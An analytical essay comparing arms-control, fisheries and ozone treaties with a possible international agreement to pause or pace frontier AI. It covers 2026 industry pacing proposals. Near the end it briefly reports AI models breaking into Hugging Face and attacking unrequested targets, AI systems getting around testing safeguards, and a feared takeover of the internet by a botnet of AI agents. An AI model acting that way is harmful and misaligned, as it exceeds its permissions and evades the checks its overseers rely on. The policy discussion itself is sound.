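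The inspections have gaps even among members. They apply to "all peaceful nuclear activities" of non-nuclear-weapon states, so the five recognised powers don't have to open anything, although each has volunteered some civilian sites. The treaty also doesn't forbid non-nuclear-weapon states from building reactors for submarines, a military use, and the standard inspection agreement lets them take nuclear material out of routine inspection for that purpose. Australia, which plans to buy American nuclear-powered submarines, would be the first to use this clause unless Brazil finishes its own submarine sooner. Because the fuel in American submarines is weapons-grade, Australia has had to negotiate special arrangements with the agency.

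An AI treaty that exempted military uses would have the same weakness, since inspections would depend on the purpose a government declared. A cut-off date would be harder to apply to AI than to bombs, because benchmark scores are too imprecise to show exactly when a developer reached a given level.

### Forty-four required states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 180 days after all 44 states it names have ratified it. According to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the 44 are the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors.

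Britain, China and Russia in particular wanted to make sure the treaty bound India, Pakistan and Israel, and the reactor rule covered all three without singling them out. It also covered countries that nobody suspected of planning a test, such as Colombia, which did not ratify until 2008. India saw the list as an attempt to pressure it into joining and blocked the treaty in Geneva. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

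Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, by the nuclear-risk nonprofit NTI, names eight states whose ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia became the ninth in November 2023 when it withdrew its ratification. Twenty-nine years after the treaty opened for signature, a declaration posted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expressed regret over Russia's withdrawal and urged the "remaining nine" to ratify.

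Every state on the list has a veto. If each of the 44 governments had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify is 0.95^44, or about 10%. In practice, governments' decisions affect one another. One ratification could set off others, but so far this influence has mostly discouraged ratification. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 (ExchangeMonitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2016), and Russia said in 2023 that it was only matching the American position. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argued around 2010 that US ratification could prompt other states to follow, though it saw no excuse for China and India to wait.

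Governments have nevertheless mostly behaved as if the ban applied. The five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the time the treaty opened for signature. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea has announced any nuclear explosions, six of them between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's preparatory organisation already runs a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six.

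Members cannot request inspections until the missing ratifications bring the treaty into force. After that, a member that suspects a secret test can request an inspection of the site, which needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the executive council. Inspections would be useful now, because the United States accuses China of having resumed testing. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss the accusation, but neither country can call for an inspection. In Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021), UN secretary-general António Guterres complained that the world had been in a "state of limbo for too long" and said that no moratorium could replace the treaty.

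The Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause that included "all key actors" set a similar condition but did not name the actors. The test ban suggests that such a condition can keep an agreement from ever taking legal effect without preventing considerable voluntary restraint. That restraint lasted partly because the powers that stopped testing had already tested hundreds of times and knew that their weapons worked, whereas an AI developer that stops training gives up improvements it still wants.

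### Treaties between two rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a long list of parties by negotiating only with each other. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, under inspections that a larger group of states would have struggled to agree on.

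China wasn't a party to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and went on building the kinds of missiles it banned. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited all other countries to join the ban, but none did. Ten years later the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

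The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019 on the legal ground that Russia had tested and deployed a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, but the other NATO members supported the American finding. President Trump had also complained that China, which was not a party to the treaty, could build missiles that the United States could not. The Russian missile would probably have been enough to end the treaty eventually, but China's absence gave the United States something to gain by leaving. It could now put such missiles in Asia, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for them to the Philippines.

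New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired in February 2026. On their arms control podcast, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) noted that this left the two countries without any such limit for the first time in decades, and mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

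Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. By December 2026, the United States was not negotiating with either country.

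The United States argues that China should be included because it now has to deter two large nuclear powers at once, one of which faces no limits on its arsenal. China replies that its arsenal is much smaller. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) presents this as a main reason for China's reluctance. At the start of 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, Russia about 4,300 and China about 600. A single limit for all three at the American or Russian level would let China's stockpile grow sixfold, while a freeze would hold it permanently at a sixth of the American number.

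Trump described this bargaining to Fox News before he met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said China was willing to stop building weapons if the United States cut 2,000, which he called "a hard thing" to do. If his account is accurate, the cut would still have left the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China.

The three presidents met in Shenzhen after two months of public hints. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026) reported Trump's proposal in September, and in The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026) a Kremlin spokesman described talks with Washington as "long overdue". At the summit, the presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they agreed on no limits and no steps towards any. Xi left out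 China's usual statement that it won't negotiate until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. The omission may reflect a real change in China's position, or he may simply not have repeated the statement.

The editorial by Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes instead that Washington and Moscow first return to talks on replacing New START, with all five recognised nuclear powers freezing the size of their forces in the meantime. China would be asked to stop expanding its arsenal, but not to accept a formal place below the others. Kimball has campaigned for arms control for decades and is a harsh critic of Trump, but events support him on one point, that the United States has ended up with no treaty because it insisted on one with three members.

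An AI agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all of the strongest developers. It would start roughly where the INF Treaty did in 1987, when third countries were too far behind to matter. China's missiles took about two decades to become an argument against that treaty. AI developers can catch up in months, as DeepSeek did, so negotiators would have much less time before they had to bring in other countries.

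### Trade limits on countries that stay out

A treaty can also penalize states that stay out. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules and restricts trade in them with countries that haven't joined.

| Schedule | Example | Trade with a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use | Banned from the start |
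| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Banned since April 2000, in both directions |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once a weapon itself | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use |

The ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty put pressure on governments to join, because those chemicals have ordinary industrial buyers. American chemical companies warned the Senate that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The trade ban began three years later, which gave other countries time to join.

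Only four UN members remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The members finished destroying their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, in 2023. Trade pressure does not fully explain this record, since most armed forces no longer had much use for the weapons. It also did nothing to make members comply once they had joined. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and used chemical weapons while it was a party.

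Taiwan isn't a UN member and can't join the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its chemical industry is subject to the treaty's trade limits even if it follows the treaty's rules. The negotiators probably didn't intend this. An AI treaty that reserved advanced chips for its members would have a much worse version of the same problem, because Taiwan manufactures most of those chips.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion. India had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States, after promising to use both only for peaceful purposes. It called the explosion peaceful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbade its members to send nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state without inspections, and a committee of exporters was working out what that covered. But France, a major exporter, hadn't joined the treaty,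 so in 1975 seven supplier countries, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London outside it. They published common export rules in 1978, and the group now has 48 members.

Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has asked its members to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. In effect, a country that stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost access to most of the world's nuclear trade. In 2008, under strong American pressure, the group exempted India, which agreed to inspections at its civilian reactors but not its military ones. India gained many of the benefits of being a recognised nuclear power without joining the treaty or giving up any warheads.

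The nuclear supplier group slowed several programmes and made them more expensive, as American chip controls have done in China, but neither blocked every way of getting the technology. Pakistan, for example, built its uranium enrichment plant with stolen Dutch designs and parts bought from European firms. Many developing countries also see the group as a cartel that protects its own members' sales, and they would be even more suspicious of a similar arrangement for chips, because a few companies supply almost everybody.

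### Leaving the landmine ban

The campaigners behind the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, went ahead without the main military powers. Talks in the usual UN forum had stalled because every state had to agree, so Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban. 122 countries signed it that December. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

The ban had effects beyond its membership. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), drawing on the campaigners' annual survey, reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and that even the major powers outside the treaty largely avoided using mines for years. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), the United States used mines only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002, and stopped making new ones.

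Russia, which is not a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, laid mines on a huge scale after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. Their *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Poland's Ministry of National Defence, 2025) argued that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" on NATO's eastern border. Finland also decided to leave. The five governments filed their withdrawal notices between 27 June and 20 August 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025), and each withdrawal took effect six months later.

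In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal*, Stubb cited his country's long border with Russia, "which is not a party". But Russia's absence can't be the whole explanation. Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined in 2004 and 2005, and Finland in 2012, all knowing that Russia was outside. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of the Finnish case by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, puts most weight on new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine. It also mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. The four that decided to leave had accepted Russia's absence for up to 22 years, and did so only after Russia went to war in Ukraine.

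MAG, a charity that clears mines, reports in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that three countries recently joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which now has 162 members. The damage to the treaty goes beyond the five exits. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again, and in December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the limits on where American forces may lay them. Landmine Monitor (2025) had already criticised the United States for sending mines to Ukraine in 2024, which ended a 32-year halt on exports. The exits also make it harder for Finnish troops to train and fight beside Swedish ones, because Sweden interprets the treaty strictly.

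### Finland's reasoning applied to AI

On 21 September 2026 President Stubb of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint initiative with Norway. It refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported mandatory tests for frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In late October Finland and Norway held an online meeting on the next steps with leaders from 29 countries.

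*Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026), a comment piece for Morocco World News, sets this beside the army's plan to buy a million mines for about €100 million. Finland left one agreement because a dangerous neighbour had never joined it, and is now asking for another that the countries with the strongest models may not join. Zaghloul argues that Stubb's own reasoning shows where the AI initiative could fail.

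The comparison is fair as a warning about restraint under threat. Several AI companies have already made their promises to pause depend on what competitors do, which is close to Stubb's argument. But Finland had mines to give up and has no frontier model, so very little would change if it left an AI agreement. An exit by the United States or China would matter, but neither has yet joined an agreement it could leave.

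The comparison also assumes that a country protects itself by having the weapon. That is plausible for hacking, where a country with a strong model can use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems first. The assumption fails if the danger is losing control of an AI system, since a second uncontrolled system would protect nobody from the first. Governments that fear losing control have less reason to leave an agreement when an outsider races ahead, though they would have more reason to stop the outsider by other means.

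The largest difference is how quickly a party can resume the banned activity after leaving. Finland had destroyed its old stock of mines, and its factories should be making new ones by 2028, about two years after it left the mine ban treaty. An AI company that had paused but kept its processors and staff could restart a training run within weeks. The time a treaty gives its members to react to a withdrawal is therefore much more important for AI.

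| Treaty | Ratifications needed to take effect | Notice required to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Britain, Soviet Union and 40 others | 3 months |
| Test-ban treaty | All 44 listed states | 6 months |
| INF Treaty | Both parties | 6 months |
| New START | Both parties | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 states | 90 days |
| Landmine ban | 40 states | 6 months, and no exit during armed conflict |

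Suppose a pause treaty copied the landmine ban's six-month notice period for withdrawal, and a non-party three months behind the leaders kept going at full speed. Even if a member gave notice on the first day of the pause, the non-party would catch up halfway through the notice period. Negotiators could shorten the notice period or let members resume at once when a non-party passes an agreed level of capability. But members would then have less time to respond if one of them left, so the treaty would reassure them less.

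Forbidding exit in an emergency also has a drawback. Ukraine ratified the landmine ban in 2005 and can't leave while it is at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, though the other members say the text doesn't allow suspension. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, think Ukraine's position helps explain why the five states on NATO's eastern side left when they did, while they still lawfully could. An AI treaty that barred its members from leaving once a rival broke away would give nervous governments the same reason to leave early.

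## Fisheries agreements, newcomers and fleets that stay outside

Fisheries agreements deal with fleets that can arrive next season, whereas arms control treaties deal with governments that have a weapon or would need years to build one. Coastal states control fishing up to 200 nautical miles from their shores. Any state's ships may fish on the high seas beyond that, so if a group of countries agrees to catch less there, it leaves more fish for everyone who didn't agree.

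Owners can also avoid a rule by registering their ships in a country that hasn't accepted it, because a ship on the high seas is governed mainly by the state whose flag it flies. In 2006, the commission that manages Antarctic fisheries blacklisted the *Thunder*, a ship that poached toothfish. It kept fishing under several flags, including Mongolia's and Nigeria's, until it sank off West Africa in 2015.

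For a long time, countries that had agreed to limits had few legal means of stopping ships from countries that hadn't. According to *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a ship that ignored an agreement its flag state hadn't joined was "unregulated" but not illegal. A navy could seize it for fishing without permission 199 miles from the coast, but not for catching the same fish two miles further out. In 1994 Australia, Japan and New Zealand set up a commission to save the southern bluefin tuna, and it had some early success. Other countries' fleets then moved in, and by the end of the decade the commission was close to breaking down.

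### Who may fish under the 1995 agreement

Regional fisheries bodies, which groups of governments set up to manage particular stocks or seas, make most of the rules. Each typically sets a total allowable catch and divides it into national quotas. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which took effect in 2001, sets out whom they should admit or keep out. It covers fish that cross between coastal waters and the high seas, and species such as tuna that migrate long distances.

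Under the United Nations (1995) agreement, a state may fish the stocks managed by a regional body only if it belongs to that body or agrees to apply its rules. Parties to the agreement that do neither must not authorise their ships to fish those stocks. A state may let its ships fish on the high seas only if it can control them, a rule that addresses a problem named in the preamble, "vessel reflagging to escape controls".

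Like a threshold for training runs, this test covers newcomers without anyone amending a list. But it binds only states that have joined the agreement. Some lawyers think the agreement's main rules have become customary law that binds everyone, while others maintain that a treaty can't create duties for a state that never accepted it.

The regional bodies must also admit any state with a "real interest" in the fishery, a phrase the agreement doesn't define. The Dutch lawyer Erik Molenaar reads it to include states that fish the stock now, states that used to, and states that never have but would like to. On that reading, almost any state could qualify. A narrower reading that counts only states already fishing favours rich countries with old fleets and leaves out developing countries that are still building theirs.

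### The new member problem

Once a body admits a newcomer, it has to decide how much the newcomer may catch. The agreement lists factors to consider, including the state of the stock, each country's past contribution to conservation, and the needs of coastal communities, but contains no formula. The economists Veijo Kaitala and Gordon Munro showed in 1997 that giving everyone an equal share can prevent an agreement from forming.

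In FAO's version of their argument, four countries spend seven years rebuilding an overfished stock. In the eighth year, a fifth country arrives, promises to obey every rule, and asks for a fifth of the catch. Suppose each founder gave up $70 million during the rebuilding, and the recovered stock is worth $400 million.

| Newcomers with a free equal share | Value of each share | Founder's net gain | Newcomer's net gain |
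|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | – |
| One | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| Two | 67 | −3 | 67 |

With two newcomers, the founders would have been better off never making the agreement. If they expect this, they won't make it. Tougher policing wouldn't help, because the newcomers have broken no rule.

The same thing could happen in an AI pause that ended with equal training allowances for every member. A company that reached the frontier in the pause's last month would get the same allowance as one that had held back for two years. DeepSeek and Moonshot were similarly late, reaching the frontier after others had signed pledges.

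Fisheries bodies have mostly given newcomers what is left over. The body for the north-west Atlantic resolved in 1999 that its stocks were fully allocated, so new members could expect only fisheries that nobody had yet divided up and a small quota labelled "Others". The north-east Atlantic body took nearly the same position, but it also lets countries that cooperate without joining fish from a special quota. If such a country later becomes a member, it keeps part of that quota.

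This protects the founders, but it gives an excluded country a reason to fish outside the rules. Letting newcomers buy quota from existing members avoids that. In the example, the fifth country would pay each founder 20 for a fifth of that founder's share, and every founder would still be 30 better off. But a poor country may not be able to pay.

### Blacklists, catch documents and two stocks

Toothfish, which restaurants sell as Chilean sea bass, was valuable enough to draw dozens of pirate fishing ships to the Southern Ocean in the 1990s. The Antarctic commission estimated that they took about 33,000 tonnes from its waters in the 1996–97 season, well above the legal catch. The commission couldn't arrest ships registered in non-member states on the high seas, but its members included the United States, Japan and the European Union, which bought most of the fish.

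From 2000, every load of toothfish needed a catch document in which the flag state confirmed where and when the ship had caught it. Members refuse imports without one. The commission also publishes a blacklist of ships that its members' ports turn away. By 2010 its estimate of the illegal catch had fallen below 2,000 tonnes. Australian and French naval patrols around their southern islands were partly responsible for the decline. The later figures are less reliable because the remaining poachers switched to nets whose catch is hard to estimate, and the commission eventually stopped estimating.

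Action against outsiders did not end overfishing of Atlantic bluefin tuna. In 1996 the commission for Atlantic tuna told its members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose flags many unregulated ships flew. Panama joined the commission in 1998, Honduras in 2001 and Belize in 2005. Yet in 2007 scientists estimated the catch in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean at 61,000 tonnes, against a legal limit of 29,500, and most of the excess came from members. *Regional Vessel Registries and Limited Access Programs*, from IATTC, the equivalent body for the eastern Pacific, states that treaties cover virtually all tuna fisheries but the race to fish continues.

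The members then cut the limit to 12,900 tonnes by 2011, required catch documents and put inspectors on boats. The stock recovered, and the annual limit for 2023 to 2025 was 40,570 tonnes. Full membership had made these measures possible, but the members hadn't taken them for a decade.

Catch documents work because fish have to be landed at a port, where officials can ask for papers. Officials can do the same for AI chips, but model weights don't pass through ports, so a government that wanted to refuse an uncertified Kimi model would have to police downloads.

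### The Donut Hole and the Arctic

The Donut Hole is a patch of high seas between the American and Russian zones of the Bering Sea. When the two countries pushed foreign fleets out of their own waters in the 1980s, ships from Japan, South Korea, Poland and China went there to fish for pollock. NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, has tables of their catches.

| Year | Catch in the Donut Hole (tonnes) |
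|---|---|
| 1984 | 181,200 |
| 1986 | 1,039,800 |
| 1989 | 1,447,600 |
| 1991 | 293,400 |
| 1992 | 10,000 |

In December 1991 the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that American officials feared, correctly, that the fleets would wipe out the stock before any plan was in place. The countries agreed to stop fishing from 1993. In 1994 they opened for signature a convention with almost perfect coverage, which included the two coastal states and all four fishing nations.

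By then few pollock were left to protect. NOAA estimates that the stock in the wider basin fell from about 4 million tonnes in 1988 to 183,000 tonnes in 2009. The convention let members send ships to check for a recovery, and in 2000 a Chinese trawler spent 40 days there and caught about 43 fish. *An Empty Donut Hole* calls the episode the most spectacular fishery collapse in North American history, worse than the better-known collapse of the northern cod.

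Negotiators had that failure in mind when melting ice began to open the central Arctic Ocean. In July 2015, before anyone was fishing there, the five countries with Arctic coasts promised to keep their own fishing vessels out of a zone of 1.1 million square miles, according to an Anchorage Daily News (2015) article that drew the comparison with the Donut Hole.

The five had a claim to the region, but other countries' fleets could reach it too. A promise among coastal states would not have bound the distant-water fleets that emptied the Donut Hole. So the five brought in China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the European Union, and the ten signed a binding agreement in 2018. It took effect in June 2021, after all ten had ratified it. It bars commercial fishing for 16 years, with automatic five-year extensions unless a party objects. The parties can invite other states with a real interest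 to join.

The Arctic group chose its key actors by who would be able to fish there, whereas the Bering Sea talks included those who already did. The Arctic group could also agree quickly because no company had ships, crews or loans that depended on Arctic fish. A ban on an AI capability that no developer yet has would have part of that advantage. But the leading developers would still lose something, since they have already spent heavily on pursuing that capability, and they would have to agree on how to define it before anyone had seen it.

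### Why Barrett's agreement stops at three

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) reached a discouraging conclusion about how many states will keep to an agreement that nobody can enforce. An FAO paper on environmental treaties works through the algebra.

In a model with linear benefits and quadratic costs, N identical states can each cut pollution or, equivalently, leave fish in the sea. Each unit of the total cut is worth w to every state, however large the total already is. A state that cuts q bears a cost of cq²/2, so each further unit costs it more than the last.

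A state on its own cuts until the next unit costs it as much as it gains, at q = w/c. Call this one unit of cutting. If k states sign an agreement, each counts the benefit to all k of them and so cuts k units. The remaining N − k states still cut one unit each, and the total is N − k + k². Measuring payoffs in units of w²/c, a member gets the total minus its cost of k²/2:

member's payoff = N − k + k²/2

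If one member leaves, the k − 1 who remain cut only k − 1 units each, and the leaver cuts one, at a cost of ½. The leaver gets:

leaver's payoff = N + k² − 3k + 3/2

The gain from leaving is the second minus the first, which simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 3)/2. For any N, it is negative with two members, zero with three and positive with four or more.

| Members (of 10 states) | Payoff for staying | Payoff for leaving | Gain from leaving |
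|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

A state that leaves a four-member agreement saves 7.5 in costs and loses 6 in benefits, because the total cut falls from 22 units to 16. It ends up 1.5 better off. If all ten states joined, each would get 50, compared with 9.5 under no agreement, but any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving. The agreement shrinks to three members, and the ten states together get 143 out of a possible 500.

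The number three comes from these particular curves. The FAO paper lists other cost and benefit functions that give anything from no members to all N, and *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that three countries are too many for some problems while 200 are few for others. The FAO paper's more durable result, reached after trying several such models, is that large agreements tend to hold only where they achieve little. Where cooperation would gain a great deal, restraint is usually expensive and countries are strongly tempted to leave.

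Meeting every year does not solve this, even though it lets governments punish a cheat later. Any number of states could sustain full cooperation if they could credibly threaten to stop cooperating for ever. But carrying out that threat would hurt the states making it, and they would soon want to renegotiate, so a state that expects this has little reason to fear the threat.

### What a trade ban adds

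The members of Barrett's agreement can punish a leaver only by doing less themselves. A trade ban would let them withhold trade too. To keep all ten states in, the ban would have to reduce a leaver's payoff by at least 31.5, or 3.5 for each of the nine members that stopped trading with it.

Bans also hurt the countries that impose them. Suppose each broken trading link costs both sides 5. With seven members, one that leaves gets 39.5 minus 30, or 9.5, while one that stays gets 27.5 minus 15, or 12.5. Nobody leaves, and the three outsiders gain by joining. With only five members, staying is worth −7.5 and leaving 1.5, so the agreement collapses. *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* reaches the similar result that sanctions enlarge coalitions that are already big, while retaliation can break up small ones.

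The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best real example. Its trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Like the chemical weapons treaty's limits on trade with outsiders, these rules gave industry a reason to want its government in the protocol. The protocol exempts any non-party that can show it complies, an option the chemical weapons treaty does not give Taiwan.

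The threat also covered products. The parties banned refrigerators and other goods that contained the chemicals, and said they would consider banning goods made with them, such as electronics. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) treats South Korea as the most important case. South Korea was on the way to making all the chemicals it needed, but it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, largely to markets that might have closed. It joined in 1992. A year later, the parties decided that a ban on goods made with the chemicals wasn't worth the trouble, because a finished circuit board often contains no trace of them.

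China and India had less to fear from a ban and asked for money. The parties set up a fund that paid developing countries the extra cost of switching, starting with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and added $80 million for China and India. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. By 1997 the protocol had 163 members. The OECD doesn't think anyone can separate the effect of the trade rules from that of the money. In its account, the fund brought in the largest outsiders, and each new member shrank the market that the remaining outsiders could still trade in.

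*Earth stewardship* describes this as turning a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by defecting whatever the others do, into a coordination problem, in which each wants to join once enough others have. The protocol also benefited from luck, because substitutes arrived sooner and cost less than industry had predicted, which made it cheaper to stay in.

### Where AI departs from the model

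The small number of signatories in Barrett's result is less worrying for AI than for the climate, because the United States and China have nearly all the strongest developers, and in the model both countries sign when there are only two. But the model assumes identical states. Between the United States and China, the leader gives up more by stopping, and the follower gets a chance to catch up.

Linear benefits are a worse fit. If AI's danger is of the weakest-link kind, partial restraint may be worth almost nothing. That could make cooperation easier, provided everyone knew at what level of capability the danger began. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a loss. The results suggest that people cooperate when they know the threshold fairly precisely and often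 fail to when they don't. The experimenters think the uncertainty may have to fall to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value. Nobody can estimate the threshold for AI that precisely.

A state can save money by staying outside a pollution treaty, but staying outside an AI pause may also give it power over the members. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore judges an agreement by how much a country would improve its chance of winning the race by breaking it first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arguing that building it would endanger the builder too. Each government would then prefer restraint if it trusted the others to hold back, and a treaty would need little enforcement. Which paper is right depends on whether governments believe they could control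 what they built. The American and Chinese governments currently act as if being ahead were worth the risk.

The model also assumes that everyone can see who has left. Catches are already hard to count, and a training run can take place in a building that looks like any other data centre. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower, with monitoring costs and secret cheating. In Gan's model, the follower learns partly from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its raw lead suggests. But the world's computing power keeps growing, so each month a cheat needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less time to respond.

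In Gan's worked example, the pause lasts 18.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both sides also do equal amounts of verified safety research, and 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved as well. The exact lengths depend on the assumptions, but the pause ends in each case, whereas members of a fishery agreement have more to protect each year because a rested stock grows.

Trade penalties would also work differently for AI. Advanced chips are the natural good to withhold, and China is already building an industry to replace the American ones. South Korea could make the banned chemicals for itself, but it couldn't replace its foreign customers. To have the same hold on an outsider, an AI agreement would probably have to restrict what the outsider sells as well as what it buys. The Montreal bargain also includes money, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests sharing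 AI resources and technology to attract countries that aren't at the frontier. That might win over a government that wants access to strong models, but it offers much less to one that thinks it can build the strongest model itself.

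## The 2026 proposals to pace the frontier

In 2026, staff and chief executives at the companies that an AI agreement would have to bind began proposing one. The Future of Life Institute, which is outside the industry, had called for a pause in 2023, but no laboratory stopped. The 2026 proposals ask instead for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI progress without stopping it.

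Anthropic made an early proposal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes an essay by the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a credible pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. This is close to the institute's "all key actors", and it doesn't name the laboratories either.

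In July, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,171 signatories. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. The named signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

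Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought companies should slow down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

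The heads of three rival laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right". He had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter but had not joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier. In an interview released the same day, he said his company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. Berkowitz does not mention anyone from Meta, Amazon or Microsoft.

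### Three widening circles

Amodei's plan starts with single companies and ends with rival governments. He doesn't insist that the steps happen strictly in order.

| Step | Who is counted | Who decides | What Amodei asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | The company itself, until governments require it | Ongoing access for outside evaluators, much like an employee's |
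| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democratic countries | The companies together, with government help where the law gets in the way | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments, above all the United States and China | The governments | Agreements whose compliance each side can verify |

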